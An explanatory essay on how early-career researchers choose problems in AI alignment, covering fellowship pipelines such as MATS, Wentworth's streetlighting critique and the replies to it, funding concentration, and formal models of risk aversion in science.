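# How early-career researchers choose problems, and whether AI alignment rewards the wrong ones

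## Problem choice in science and how newcomers enter alignment research

Problem choice is the decision about which research question to work on. Sociologists and economists have studied it for more than half a century because scientists' choices largely determine the direction of their field. The decision matters most for early-career researchers, meaning anyone between a first research project and a first independent post, including students, fellows, postdocs and recent hires. They have little time or money to lose on a problem that does not work out, and few earlier results for an employer to judge them by.

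AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and governance. Some people in the field say that newcomers tend to work on problems that yield quick results but do little to reduce the danger from advanced AI. They call this streetlighting, which means working where results are easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. They assume that newcomers choose their problems, which is only partly true.

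### A newcomer's first two years

The field is small. In September 2025, roughly 600 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on technical AI safety at some 70 organisations, about twice the number in 2022. Another 500 or so people did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These estimates come from lists of organisations and miss many academics and engineers who do relevant work under another name. If the technical figure has kept growing at 21% a year, the rate that best fits the data, it would now be between 750 and 800.

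Companies and non-profits do much of the alignment research, and universities do a shrinking share, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Many researchers skip journals and post their findings as preprints, or on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. So only some alignment researchers follow the academic path of doctorate, articles and tenure, and a second career path has developed alongside it.

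*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide for applicants, describes the steps into the field. People start with short courses from BlueDot, a training organisation, each lasting about a week. Next they learn to run experiments on language models, usually through ARENA, a month-long bootcamp whose materials others work through in online study groups. They then join fellowships, which last some months and pair each newcomer with a mentor and a project. The part-time, unpaid, online fellowships are easier to enter. SPAR, the largest of them, accepts about 20% of people who apply to several of its projects. The full-time, paid fellowships admit perhaps 3% to 10%, and Anthropic's took 32 people from more than 2,000 applications in late 2025. Fellows then move on to a job or a grant for independent work. One or two part-time fellowships, a full-time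 one and an extension take one to two years in total, not counting the waits between application rounds.

People advance by producing visible output. The same guide gives this much more weight than a line on a résumé. It ranks accepted conference papers above forum posts and preprints, and papers at top machine-learning conferences above all of these. Its author estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person entering a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at one of those top conferences, or something equivalent. If that is right, the pressure to produce publishable work begins before anyone has paid the newcomer to do research.

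The largest full-time programme is MATS, a non-profit fellowship in Berkeley and London. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers (5.7%) for summer 2026. Of the applicants, 804 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked 189 of them. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had selected the empirical track, which covers experiments on existing models rather than theory or policy, though applicants could select several tracks. Transformer reported that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years. Most of that growth must have come early, because MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 applications for the sixth cohort and 2,210, before duplicates were removed, for the tenth.

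The summer 2026 MATS cohort had room for 120 fellows, and the programme has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). If the others are as large, about 360 people a year will pass through one programme, in a field with well under a thousand full-time technical researchers by the count above. The way MATS matches people to projects could then shape the field more than any newcomer's opinion of which problems matter.

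Mentors often supply the project. On MATS's *Summer 2026* page, each mentor describes how projects are chosen, and the arrangements vary considerably. A group that builds cybersecurity benchmarks tells applicants "We will assign the project direction" but lets them choose their tactics. Another mentor proposes several projects by default but will consider other ideas. A third, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, discusses both sides' interests and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. In the "megastream", where a large pool of mentors shares one application, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows try some for about a week and submit preferences, and whoever pitched the project becomes its main mentor. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens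 of fellowships*, therefore treats the projects on offer as bets by senior researchers.

The main phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows write a research plan midway and present a poster at the end, and about 75% go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2026). Admission to the extension depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster. MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy only in the extension. A fellow therefore has about three months to produce work that impresses a mentor, who in many cases proposed the project.

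By MATS's count, 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in alignment, transparency or security. Of the 123 alumni who answered when MATS asked in 2025 what the programme had done for them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Participation was voluntary, and successful alumni are more likely to reply, so respondents probably viewed the programme more favourably than alumni overall. They still mentioned credentials and contacts about as often as skills.

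### How scientists say they choose

Older sciences offer a comparison. The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Jonathan Cole (1994) interviewed scientists to find out whether eminent researchers follow different strategies from "rank-and-file" ones. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* (Horlings and Gurney, 2012) reports that the scientists asked how important a problem was, how their peers would respond to a solution, how hard it would be, and how long results would take, and then looked at the competition. Established scientists mostly thought it a waste of time to work on what others were already pursuing, but they would enter a contested field if the problem was of the highest importance and they thought they could solve it first.

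The two groups differed on competition and difficulty. Eminent scientists were more willing to compete. Rank-and-file scientists preferred to avoid problems that others had taken up, but they crowded into specialties where the problems were less complex. These behaviors are compatible, because a person can pick a popular, manageable area and then look for a problem within it that nobody else has taken up. A count of papers by topic would still show clustering.

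Interviews of this kind show how scientists believe they chose their problems, but the actual choices may have been less orderly. They also cannot show that boldness makes people eminent, because someone who tried to solve a major, contested problem and failed would probably not have been eminent enough to be interviewed.

Horlings and Gurney add a reason why concern for reputation draws researchers to crowded topics. Being first is easier in a tiny niche, but few peers are there to notice, so priority is worth more in a crowded one, even though it is harder to win. Newcomers who soon need references and job offers therefore have reason to choose a topic that many peers follow. Horlings and Gurney's study followed the publications of 43 condensed-matter physicists. During the doctorate, these physicists worked in one problem area, often unconnected to their later work. As postdocs, they tried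 several areas and dropped those that yielded little. Their first topic, which a supervisor may well have assigned, did not determine what they worked on for the rest of their careers. It is less clear whether this holds in alignment, where a newcomer may go from a first project to a permanent job in the time a physicist needs for the first part of a doctorate.

In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) turns similar considerations into advice. He plots problems by feasibility, measured by the expected time to finish, and interest, measured by the expected gain in knowledge. A researcher should discard any problem that is both less feasible and less interesting than another, then choose among the rest according to career stage. A beginning graduate student needs an easy problem, because early success builds confidence. The second project can be more ambitious,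 and a new head of a laboratory may look for a grand challenge that divides into smaller pieces. On this view, an easy first project is sound training, and the concern is researchers who never move on to harder ones.

Alon also thinks scientists discuss problem choice too little, and that this leads people to pick whatever will get them published in a valued journal and so bring them a job and tenure. New members of Alon's laboratory must wait three months before committing to a problem, which is as long as the entire main MATS phase. The comparison is a little unfair because a MATS mentor has usually done some of the searching beforehand, but that also means fellows get little practice at finding problems.

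### Importance, tractability and research taste

Importance is how much good solving a problem would do. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of work or money would produce. Some writers combine the two. In *Choosing the problem*, the mathematician Richard Hamming argued that large consequences do not make a problem important unless someone has a way to attack it. He noted that, to his knowledge, nobody at Bell Telephone Laboratories had worked on time travel or antigravity in 30 years. Keeping the terms separate makes the trade-off between importance and tractability easier to see.

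Suppose a researcher can spend a year on one of three problems. The expected value of that year is the chance of solving the chosen problem times the value of a solution.

| Problem | Value if solved | Chance of solving it | Chance of a paper | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vital and very hard | 100 | 2% | 20% | 2.0 |
| B: useful and tractable | 10 | 30% | 60% | 3.0 |
| C: useful and easy to publish on | 10 | 5% | 90% | 0.5 |

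Problem B is the best choice, although a solution to A would be worth ten times as much. It can therefore be reasonable to prefer a more tractable problem. C offers the surest paper but only a sixth of B's expected value, so it is a mistake to choose C because papers come easily there and feel like progress. A researcher who considers only how easy it is to get a paper from a problem will not notice when those papers contribute little to solving it.

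Crowding changes this calculation. Suppose ten people are already working on B, each with an independent 30% chance of success. An eleventh person makes a difference only if all ten fail, which has probability 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%. That person's expected contribution is 0.028 × 0.3 × 10, or less than 0.1, so they would do far more good alone on problem A. In real research, ten people may share a blind spot, or one may need another's partial result, so an extra person can add much less or much more than the formula gives. But the right question for a newcomer is still what one more person would add, which can't be inferred from the average worth of the topic.

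The AI systems that most worry alignment researchers may not exist yet, and a method that works on today's models may fail on later ones. So researchers fall back on research taste, the ability to judge in advance which research questions are worth pursuing. *Research Taste*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that steers researchers towards "productive lines of inquiry". "Productive" could mean that the research yields papers or that it improves safety.

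Employers value this ability but have trouble identifying it. MATS tests research taste in its application, but an analysis by MATS (2026) found that what applicants submitted explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. The publication record was the most consistent signal, which gives selectors a legitimate reason to reward papers. When Anthropic opened a residency for established technical leaders in November, it wrote that judging what is worth doing is increasingly what matters most in AI research as models improve (Anthropic, 2026). Even those senior residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline.

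### Four questions inside the charge

The complaint about newcomers bundles together several claims that need different evidence:

1. Do newcomers cluster on a few topics?
2. Do they cluster where publishable output comes easily?
3. Are those problems worth less, for one more researcher, than the alternatives?
4. Do rewards cause the clustering?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. Newcomers might crowd into a topic because it is the most valuable one open to them, and paper counts alone could not rule that out. Quick output might also mean that a problem really is tractable, as with problem B. Comparing the value of problems is hardest because it requires judgements about research that few people have tried and AI systems that nobody has built.

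Other causes are also possible. Mentors may offer only a narrow range of projects. Newcomers may choose problems that suit the skills and computers they have. There may also be a selection effect, where a field's topics change because of who stays and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. If people with quick results get the jobs, the field drifts towards quick topics even when everyone chooses sincerely. The remedy depends on the cause. Telling fellows to be braver would do little if their mentors pick the projects, and offering a wider range of projects would not help much if the next selection committee still counts papers.

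## The argument that alignment rewards easy problems, and the replies

John Wentworth made the most discussed version of the streetlighting charge in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He had hoped the field would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster, but wrote that this hope was "basically dead". He thinks the ideas that spread best among alignment researchers are those that offer easy problems, and that few people work on the problems that might decide whether humanity survives. Much of the work he wants more of is theoretical research, which he does himself.

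He assumes that most alignment work is misdirected and links to earlier criticisms instead of arguing the point himself, because answering every researcher's defence of their own work would fill hundreds of pages. He tries to explain how a field could end up in that position. A reader who doubts the premise can still ask whether the process he describes is real.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who enter alignment through a fellowship or a short grant. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. Bob chooses debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a human judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance.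 Bob has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he stays, and his funders keep paying him.

Funders find it very hard to measure how much Bob's work improves humanity's chances, but they can easily see that he has produced something. If Alice had stayed, she might have burned out or lost her funding for lack of output. If this happens with many newcomers, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems. Wentworth points out that this selection effect would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. So even if most researchers in the field work on easy problems, that is not evidence that the field has gone wrong.

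The story fits the short first projects at MATS fairly well, but it fits less well when a mentor supplies the project, because then neither Alice nor Bob has really chosen it.

In Wentworth's experience, individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems, which selection does not explain. He explains it with the example of Carol, who starts on eliciting latent knowledge and notices that someone or something could tamper with the sensors people rely on to see what is happening. In extreme cases nobody could detect the tampering, so researchers could not find the failure, fix it and try again. Carol wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors, and Wentworth considers this the real problem. She sees nowhere to start and within seconds goes back to something easier.

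Any justification comes afterwards. She may add an assumption that removes the difficulty, and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that solving an easier version is useful progress, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the harder problem. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers whether her work needs justifying, because the people around her treat it as useful. He expects that if someone argues her out of one justification, she will find another.

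Critics asked why people would turn away from sound arguments against every kind of useless work. One defender answered that protecting a single belief can hide many flaws. For example, someone attached to the idea of confining an AI inside a sealed computer may come to deny that it could be vastly more capable than people, which makes other weak plans look safe too. But a careful researcher might give the same justifications as Carol, so we can't tell from her words alone how she reached them. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in a single attempt. Apparently they very reliably invented simplifying assumptions and said the puzzle was impossible without them. This suggests the habit is common, but researchers, unlike the workshop participants, have years to return to a problem.

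### Companies, student groups and physicists

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive, "Sam", who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and needs a safety strategy. Sam consults "Eliezer", who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and "Paul", whose views someone could stretch to argue that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's view, and an even more convenient version of it spreads through the company. The names plainly allude to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. The story is hypothetical, and Wentworth offers no record of such a decision. But a reviewer who found *The Field of AI Alignment* unhelpful on balance agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy.

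Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He believes the main route into alignment has been the university clubs of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. In his view, these clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who lack the technical background to start on the hardest problems. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, but he wouldn't require the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself.

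In the discussion that followed, Wentworth said that the physicists' main advantage is a large stock of applied mathematics. They notice that a problem resembles something they know and borrow the tools that worked there. He doubts that training can replace years of technical study, although he thinks people could do most of that study on their own. He also wants the recruits to form a community, mostly separate from the existing field, whose members would encourage one another to work on the core problems.

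Part of this account conflicts with MATS's own figures. Undergraduates made up only about 20% of its fellows over roughly four cohorts, and about half of the people it accepted were working professionals. Personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants, and student groups were the sixth largest. Student groups may still have had an indirect influence, since a club could have introduced someone to the subject years before a friend recommended MATS.

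The replies also raise a difficulty for Wentworth's remedy. One critic said the stereotypical MATS fellow was already a physics PhD or a technical professional. If such people still work mostly on easy problems, as Wentworth's premise implies, a lack of skill cannot be the main cause. The critic blamed incentives, and suggested paying more to researchers whose progress is hard to demonstrate and rewarding plans that at least try to work for superhuman AI. Wentworth's separate community would change some incentives too. But his evidence that physicists would do better comes largely from ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory where he met people who saw ways into the core problems and were, he says, making progress. Other theorists could judge whether those approaches worked, and one commenter asked what had come of the conference six months later.

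### Tractability and the disputed core

About a year after *The Field of AI Alignment* appeared, the same unfavourable reviewer repeated an earlier objection that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. On this view, Carol's first two justifications describe ordinary problem-solving. Mathematicians add an assumption to find out which part of a problem makes it hard, and they solve an easier version because the method may extend to the full one. The danger is that they never return to the hard version.

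Many "core hard problems" are also worries with no obvious first step. One example is the claim that people cannot inspect an advanced AI's output and tell whether its consequences will be good. By contrast, a researcher can start on the task of editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, and can tell when a method fails. Critics of the essay think much of the work in alignment consists of turning such worries into tasks like this.

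Theorists also disagree about what the core is. Christiano once published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. A researcher who insists on working on the core may therefore spend years on the wrong problem. One critic guessed that persisting with failing approaches has set alignment back about as much as streetlighting has. The critic's example was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, which by a rough estimate once took up 30% of researchers' time. MIRI's leaders reportedly thought several problems needed solving and concentrated on decision theory because it was the easiest to hire for. If so, MIRI, the organisation best known for insisting on the hard problems, was streetlighting too.

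Critics also dispute Wentworth's claim that Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. One researcher replied that the theoretical objections to debate and to eliciting latent knowledge do not rule out imperfect, patched-together solutions. If that is right, Alice may have given up too early, and Bob's small results may be worth having.

Wentworth answered that people can often see in advance that work will not help. His test is whether a result would still be relevant once researchers had solved the rest of the problem, when several other things about AI systems would have changed unpredictably. The test is sensible, but anyone applying it has to guess what those changes will be, and the two sides guess differently.

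### Poor work, popular work and taste

The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* later agreed that Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard. Wentworth accepted that most research in every field is bad, but objected that in alignment even the most successful ideas are bad, so newcomers learn from and copy bad ideas.

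Gao replied that AI itself advanced while most researchers focused on other work. For a long time, they looked down on simply making models larger because it was not novel. The paper on scaling laws, which described how performance improves with size, went almost unnoticed at first, and many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. This history weakens the inference that a field is failing because its popular work is poor. However, the few supporters of scaling could show clear improvements within a few years, which alignment theorists may not be able to do. Wentworth largely exempted interpretability, research on what happens inside a trained neural network, from his criticism of popular work, but he doubted that it has enough time.

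The reviewer also called the dispute largely one of taste. On this reading, Wentworth likes approaches that resemble physics and is complaining that the average alignment researcher does not. One of ILIAD's organisers, who considers mathematical theory important and neglected but also values much of the mainstream work, was uneasy about the essay and feared that sweeping dismissals would make theory harder to advocate.

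Another participant restated the case for theory without dismissing anyone, in a version that is easier to defend than Wentworth's. They argued that work on current machine-learning systems may be valuable but have so many people on it that one more adds little, while very few people work on theory.

A more favourable reviewer found the account of Carol insightful but still doubted that researchers must aim at the whole problem. The reviewer wrote that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, provided these are well enough developed. This condition is hard for newcomers to meet, since they have had little chance to develop either.

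The argument over theory has continued. In *What just happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, Richard Ngo wrote that most alignment research no longer aims at the kind of progress he values, which comes from new concepts. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, another writer's response, treats the failure to recognise that science advances through new concepts as the biggest mistake in Ngo's account.

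One critic who replied to Ngo agreed that most modern safety work is terrible but thought intelligence too complicated for a theory like those of physics. A defender of theory answered that motion and life must also have looked hopelessly complicated before Newton and Darwin, and another added that only a few people have seriously tried to develop such a theory. In the discussion of *What just happened*, an early contributor to agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed reasoning that MIRI promoted, called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems now in development. The remark carries some weight because this person enjoys the work and helped to create the field, but it is one insider's view and concerns only present systems.

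### Practice, partial solutions and the deadline

Several people applied Uri Alon's case for easy first projects to alignment. A MATS fellow can learn one subject deeply and a dozen others a little, hear experienced people argue about priorities, and then move to something else. One observer remarked that all newcomers are useless at first and some become useful with experience. If that is right, judging the field by newcomers' current work makes it look worse than it will be once they have matured.

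Opponents doubt that people move on so easily, because extensions, grants and jobs all reward visible results. One critic feared that chasing those results uses up motivation that a capable outsider could have spent thinking about the problem afresh. A junior researcher said that one good paper had been useful as proof of competence, but that the need to show progress for short grants had then kept them pushing for more papers for too long. A defender of MATS conceded the point about money and wanted some fellows to have one or two years of unconditional funding.

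The training argument also depends on newcomers finding out what the harder problems are. One commenter said that BlueDot had dropped its module on agent foundations. Someone could therefore complete the usual path without learning what else there was to work on.

Other researchers defend small results as parts of a larger solution. Wentworth says that when he explains to people why their approach cannot solve alignment, they usually reply that it is still a useful piece or a step towards something better. He answers that a piece has to fit into a full solution whose design nobody yet knows, and that they have not tried to meet this demanding requirement.

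One of Wentworth's allies conceded more than he did, and expected the alignment field of 2024 to solve the real problems eventually through collective, step-by-step streetlighting. But the ally objected that this would take far too long. Researchers in most sciences can wait for partial results to accumulate, but alignment researchers may have to finish before someone builds a dangerous system. The ally also thought that success requires understanding aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of, and small steps on familiar problems may not lead to that understanding.

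Urgency can also favour the easy problems. If only a few years remain, AI companies are unlikely to abandon their methods for a new theory in time, so work on today's methods may be the only work they can use. The disagreement is then about whether techniques for present systems will extend to much more capable ones. Bob's results are useful only if the techniques do extend, however quickly he produces them.

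### Conflicting reports from inside the field

People who know the field well describe it in incompatible ways. One had met 100 to 200 people over about two years who worked mainly on AI safety, and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work with easily visible results. Another said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and that about 90% were doing work that seemed useful for solving it. The second person's examples included Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, but they said academia and MATS might be quite different.

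Both reports could be accurate, because the two people know different researchers. Neither defined comfortable or good work in a way that someone else could apply. People also disagree about Carol. One recalled researchers saying openly, about five years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. Another objected that colleagues admire people who identify new difficulties, which would give Carol a reason to keep looking.

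Such testimony makes Wentworth's mechanisms believable and shows that some people have felt the pressures he describes, but it can't be used to estimate how many Alices leave each year or how many Bobs would choose differently if the rewards changed. People who reply to a provocative essay are probably not typical of the field, and those who have left the field, as Alice did, are less likely to reply.

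### A small circle of funders and companies

Newcomers could face a narrow choice of problems even if nobody preferred easy ones. Transformer reports that donors connected to effective altruism dominate AI safety funding, partly because they took an interest early and government agencies have shown little. One of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small group of these donors also pays for much of the training of new researchers, including at MATS and ARENA. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder too.

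Funders, company staff and independent researchers often live in the same few cities, work in the same buildings and belong to the same social groups. Transformer argues that a few ideas can therefore come to dominate. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributes the surge of interest in interpretability to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Demand from students can also reinforce a fashion, so mentors may be following newcomers' choices as well as shaping them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, wrote that students need advisers and funders need people to fund, and Transformer reports that this demand has drawn some academics into interpretability.

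Companies influence which problems researchers choose by deciding what staff can publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications. People who expected trouble publishing a result wondered why they should start the project. This is one anonymous account of one company, but the effect could also reach the newcomers whom company researchers mentor.

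The closeness lets researchers message someone they trust and get an answer at once, while even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. But it also means that fewer outsiders check the work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for avoiding academic venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Transformer also cites researchers in language processing who complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Such duplication wastes time even if the problem is important.

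These reports show that money and social ties are concentrated, but they are weaker evidence that this concentration determines what people study, because funders and researchers might have reached the same view of the risks independently. The complaint also conflicts with part of Wentworth's remedy. He wants physicists to work mostly apart from the present field so that they don't get absorbed in its fashions, whereas Transformer argues that the field should submit more of its ideas to outside criticism. A separate group of physicists could supply some of that criticism, but only if the two groups read each other's work.

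## What models of scientific reward predict about risky work

In Wentworth's example, Bob stayed in alignment and Alice left because he had results to show a funder and she didn't. A hypothetical case shows how quickly this kind of selection can change a field. Suppose 100 researchers start on one-year grants. Fifty have safe projects, each with a 90% chance of producing some output, and fifty have risky projects, each with a 20% chance. Funders renew all the grants that produced output and no others. Nobody switches projects or joins the field.

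After one round, 45 safe and 10 risky researchers remain, and after two, about 40 and 2, even though no researcher preferred easy work and no funder disliked risk. If funders also renew a random half of those who fail, many more risky researchers remain.

| | Safe | Risky | Risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After two rounds, renewing only output | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| After two rounds, also renewing half of failures | 45 | 18 | 29% |

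Whether the field has lost anything depends on what the risky projects were worth. With these success rates, a risky project is worth more on average than a safe one only if its result, when it succeeds, is worth more than 4.5 times a safe result. Below that threshold, the filter removes people whose work was worth less on average than safe work.

### When competition favours risk

The filter selects so strongly against risk because every output counts the same. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) simulated a community of 100 labs in which large successes earn more credit. Each lab is equally likely to start out conservative or risky. Conservative labs succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risky labs' success rates vary but are always much lower, and roughly a quarter to a half of these labs never succeed. Each success by a risky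 lab earns between 2 and 20 units. In every round, an old lab closes, and the lab with the most accumulated credit in a random sample founds a new lab of its own type.

Risky labs did better than their average payoffs would suggest. In one set of runs, where a risky success earned 10 units, the average risky lab could expect 0.5 units per round and a conservative one 0.8, yet each type took over about equally often. Risky labs' results vary more, so these labs fill both the bottom and the top of the ranking, and only labs near the top reproduce. Stronger competition helped risky labs further by limiting reproduction to the very best performers.

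This advantage weakened when success was hard to pass on. A student can usually apply an adviser's conservative methods to a new case, but can't count on repeating a breakthrough like relativity. When O'Connor gave each new risky lab a new success rate instead of its parent's, and a risky success earned 7 units, conservative labs tended to dominate. Something similar could happen in alignment, since learning to develop new concepts is harder than learning a standard experiment and running it on the next model.

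Labs in this simulation close because they are old, so a risky lab can survive many failures before a big success. Newcomers to alignment have much less time. O'Connor notes that the model omits the short period in which young researchers must publish to get a job, which could favour dependable projects. The simple filter is therefore the better model of a fellowship that decides on extensions after about three months, while O'Connor's simulation better describes competition between established groups.

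### Why failure looks like idleness

Funders could keep more of the risk-takers if they could tell a good attempt that failed from no attempt. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) model this difficulty mathematically as a hidden-action problem, in which rewards can depend only on results because the people giving them cannot observe effort or risk-taking. Economists usually apply such models to an employer and an employee. Here the scientific community takes the employer's place, because its customs determine how much a discovery helps a scientist's career.

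Each researcher in the model carries out one study and makes two choices:

- **Risk, r**, runs from 0 to 1. It is the chance that the study yields nothing publishable even if the researcher works as hard as possible. Riskier studies are worth more on average when they do succeed.
- **Effort, e**, also runs from 0 to 1. More effort improves the chance of a good result, but it costs the researcher c(e), and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. With no effort there is no result.

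The study produces an outcome of scientific value v, which is zero if the work is unpublishable. F(v; r, e) is the probability that the value comes out at v or lower, given the chosen risk and effort. The community pays a reward w(v), which includes money, jobs and prestige. The researcher's satisfaction with the reward is u(w), which rises more slowly as rewards grow. Getting a first job matters more than adding a second prize, so researchers dislike gambling with their livelihoods. Their payoff is

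π = ∫ u(w(v)) F(dv; r, e) − c(e)

The integral is the average satisfaction across all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, and c(e) is subtracted to account for the burden of the work. The community looks for the reward scheme that makes its members best off, within three limits. First, a better result must earn at least as much as a worse one. Second, total rewards cannot exceed what the public provides, which depends on how much science the community produces. Third, each researcher will choose the risk and effort that suit them best under the scheme.

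If the community could see effort, it would reward everyone who worked as agreed equally, whatever they found, and researchers would have no reason to avoid risk. But if effort is hidden, equal rewards give nobody a reason to work, so a publication has to be rewarded more than a failure. An unpublishable result is evidence of risk-taking but also of low effort, so any penalty for idleness also falls on honest risk-takers.

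The community could draw researchers back to risky work by giving very large rewards for major discoveries. But careers would then depend heavily on luck, which researchers dislike. Since researchers decide how their community gives out credit, they choose more even rewards and accept that science will be safer and less productive.

In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a researcher who puts effort e into a project with risk r has an e(1 − r) chance of publishing. Published results have an average value of r, so expected output is e × r × (1 − r), which is highest at full effort and r = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. The cost of effort is 0.1e², and satisfaction is the square root of the reward. The reward scheme that researchers like best yields an output of 0.203, about 19% below the maximum. A planner who cared mainly about scientific progress could get the full 0.25 by rewarding major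 results more steeply, but the researchers would be worse off.

Even a seemingly fair reward makes people cautious. Suppose researchers receive the value of what they publish. With the same formulas, a researcher working at full effort gets the highest payoff, about 0.24, by choosing r = 1/3. The more productive choice, r = 1/2, would give a payoff of 0.21. The researcher gives up some expected reward to lower the chance of getting nothing.

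Gross and Bergstrom proved that rewards push researchers to take less risk than would be most productive, but only when effort affects the chance of publication and not the quality of the published work. When effort affects both, they found the same pattern in a numerical example but could not prove it in general. They also assumed that all researchers are alike.

### Hidden effort in a field where people know each other

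The assumption of a single study fits a newcomer to alignment quite well, since an extension or a job may depend on one project. It is unrealistic for a professor, who can balance a risky project with safer ones.

The model's assumption that effort is hidden fits alignment less well. Mentors see what their fellows do, and Transformer described funders and researchers who share offices and social circles. A mentor can tell a funder that a fellow tried something sensible, worked hard and was unlucky. In the model, visible effort is enough to remove the bias against risk, even if nobody can observe the risk itself.

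Gross and Bergstrom anticipate this objection, arguing that academic supervisors can see effort too but mostly reward people according to what the wider community thinks of their results. In alignment, whether effort counts probably depends on who makes the next decision about a fellow's career. MATS extensions require a mentor's endorsement, which can take effort into account, while an employer who has never met the fellow sees mainly a list of papers. If the model is right, we should expect fellows to take more risks when selectors trust a mentor's judgment than when they rely on publications. Relying on personal knowledge also disadvantages newcomers without contacts, who have nobody to vouch for their effort when a project fails.

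Alignment also differs in who sets the rewards, because a few donors pay for much of the field. A donor who cares mostly about reducing danger is closer to the model's planner than a university department is, and could offer large rewards for major advances while leaving researchers to bear the risk. But Gross and Bergstrom doubt that a real planner could act independently, because judging discoveries takes specialist knowledge. The planner would have to ask the researchers and would end up passing on their opinions.

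The planner's remedy also requires people to recognise a major result, and the model assumes that the community can observe v. But alignment researchers disagree about whether whole lines of work have any value. A large prize for the most important result would therefore go to whatever the judges already thought important, and newcomers would have reason to work on that.

### The cost of renewing people who fail

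Adding effort to the opening example shows that lenient renewal weakens the incentive to work hard. Under the strict rule, a hard-working researcher on a risky project has a 20% chance of renewal and an idle one has none. If funders renew half of all failures at random, these chances rise to 60% and 50%, so hard work adds only 10 percentage points instead of 20. The penalty for choosing a risky project over a safe one also halves, from 70 points to 35.

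This may still be a good trade. If most people in the field care about the problem and would work hard anyway, funders lose little by trusting them. In the model, effort only makes researchers worse off, but some enjoy the work. However, after two rounds the lenient funders are supporting 63 people instead of 42, which leaves less money for new applicants.

Funders can do better if they can find evidence of effort. They could ask someone whose project failed for code, notes and an account of what went wrong, and renew funding for those who had clearly made a serious attempt. Reviewing this material would take time, and applicants may learn to write impressive accounts of very little work, but it would still separate bad luck from idleness better than a random draw.

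Gross and Bergstrom discuss a similar idea, the Registered Report. A journal reviews the design of a study and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. The researcher no longer risks having nothing to publish, but peers have to approve the plan first, which may disadvantage ideas they find strange. The format also suits experiments better than mathematics or theory, so it would do little to encourage the theoretical alignment work that Wentworth wants more of.

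### How the hope of credit can spread people out

Rewards can also move researchers away from a popular approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build physical models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. But in this example only model-building can find the structure, so the problem remains unsolved.

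Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community should have split them between the two methods. Kitcher describes each method with a function p(n), the chance that it succeeds when n people use it. This chance rises with n and levels off at the method's maximum. The best division of N people maximises p₁(n) + p₂(N − n), which is the chance that one of the methods succeeds, assuming for simplicity that they cannot both succeed.

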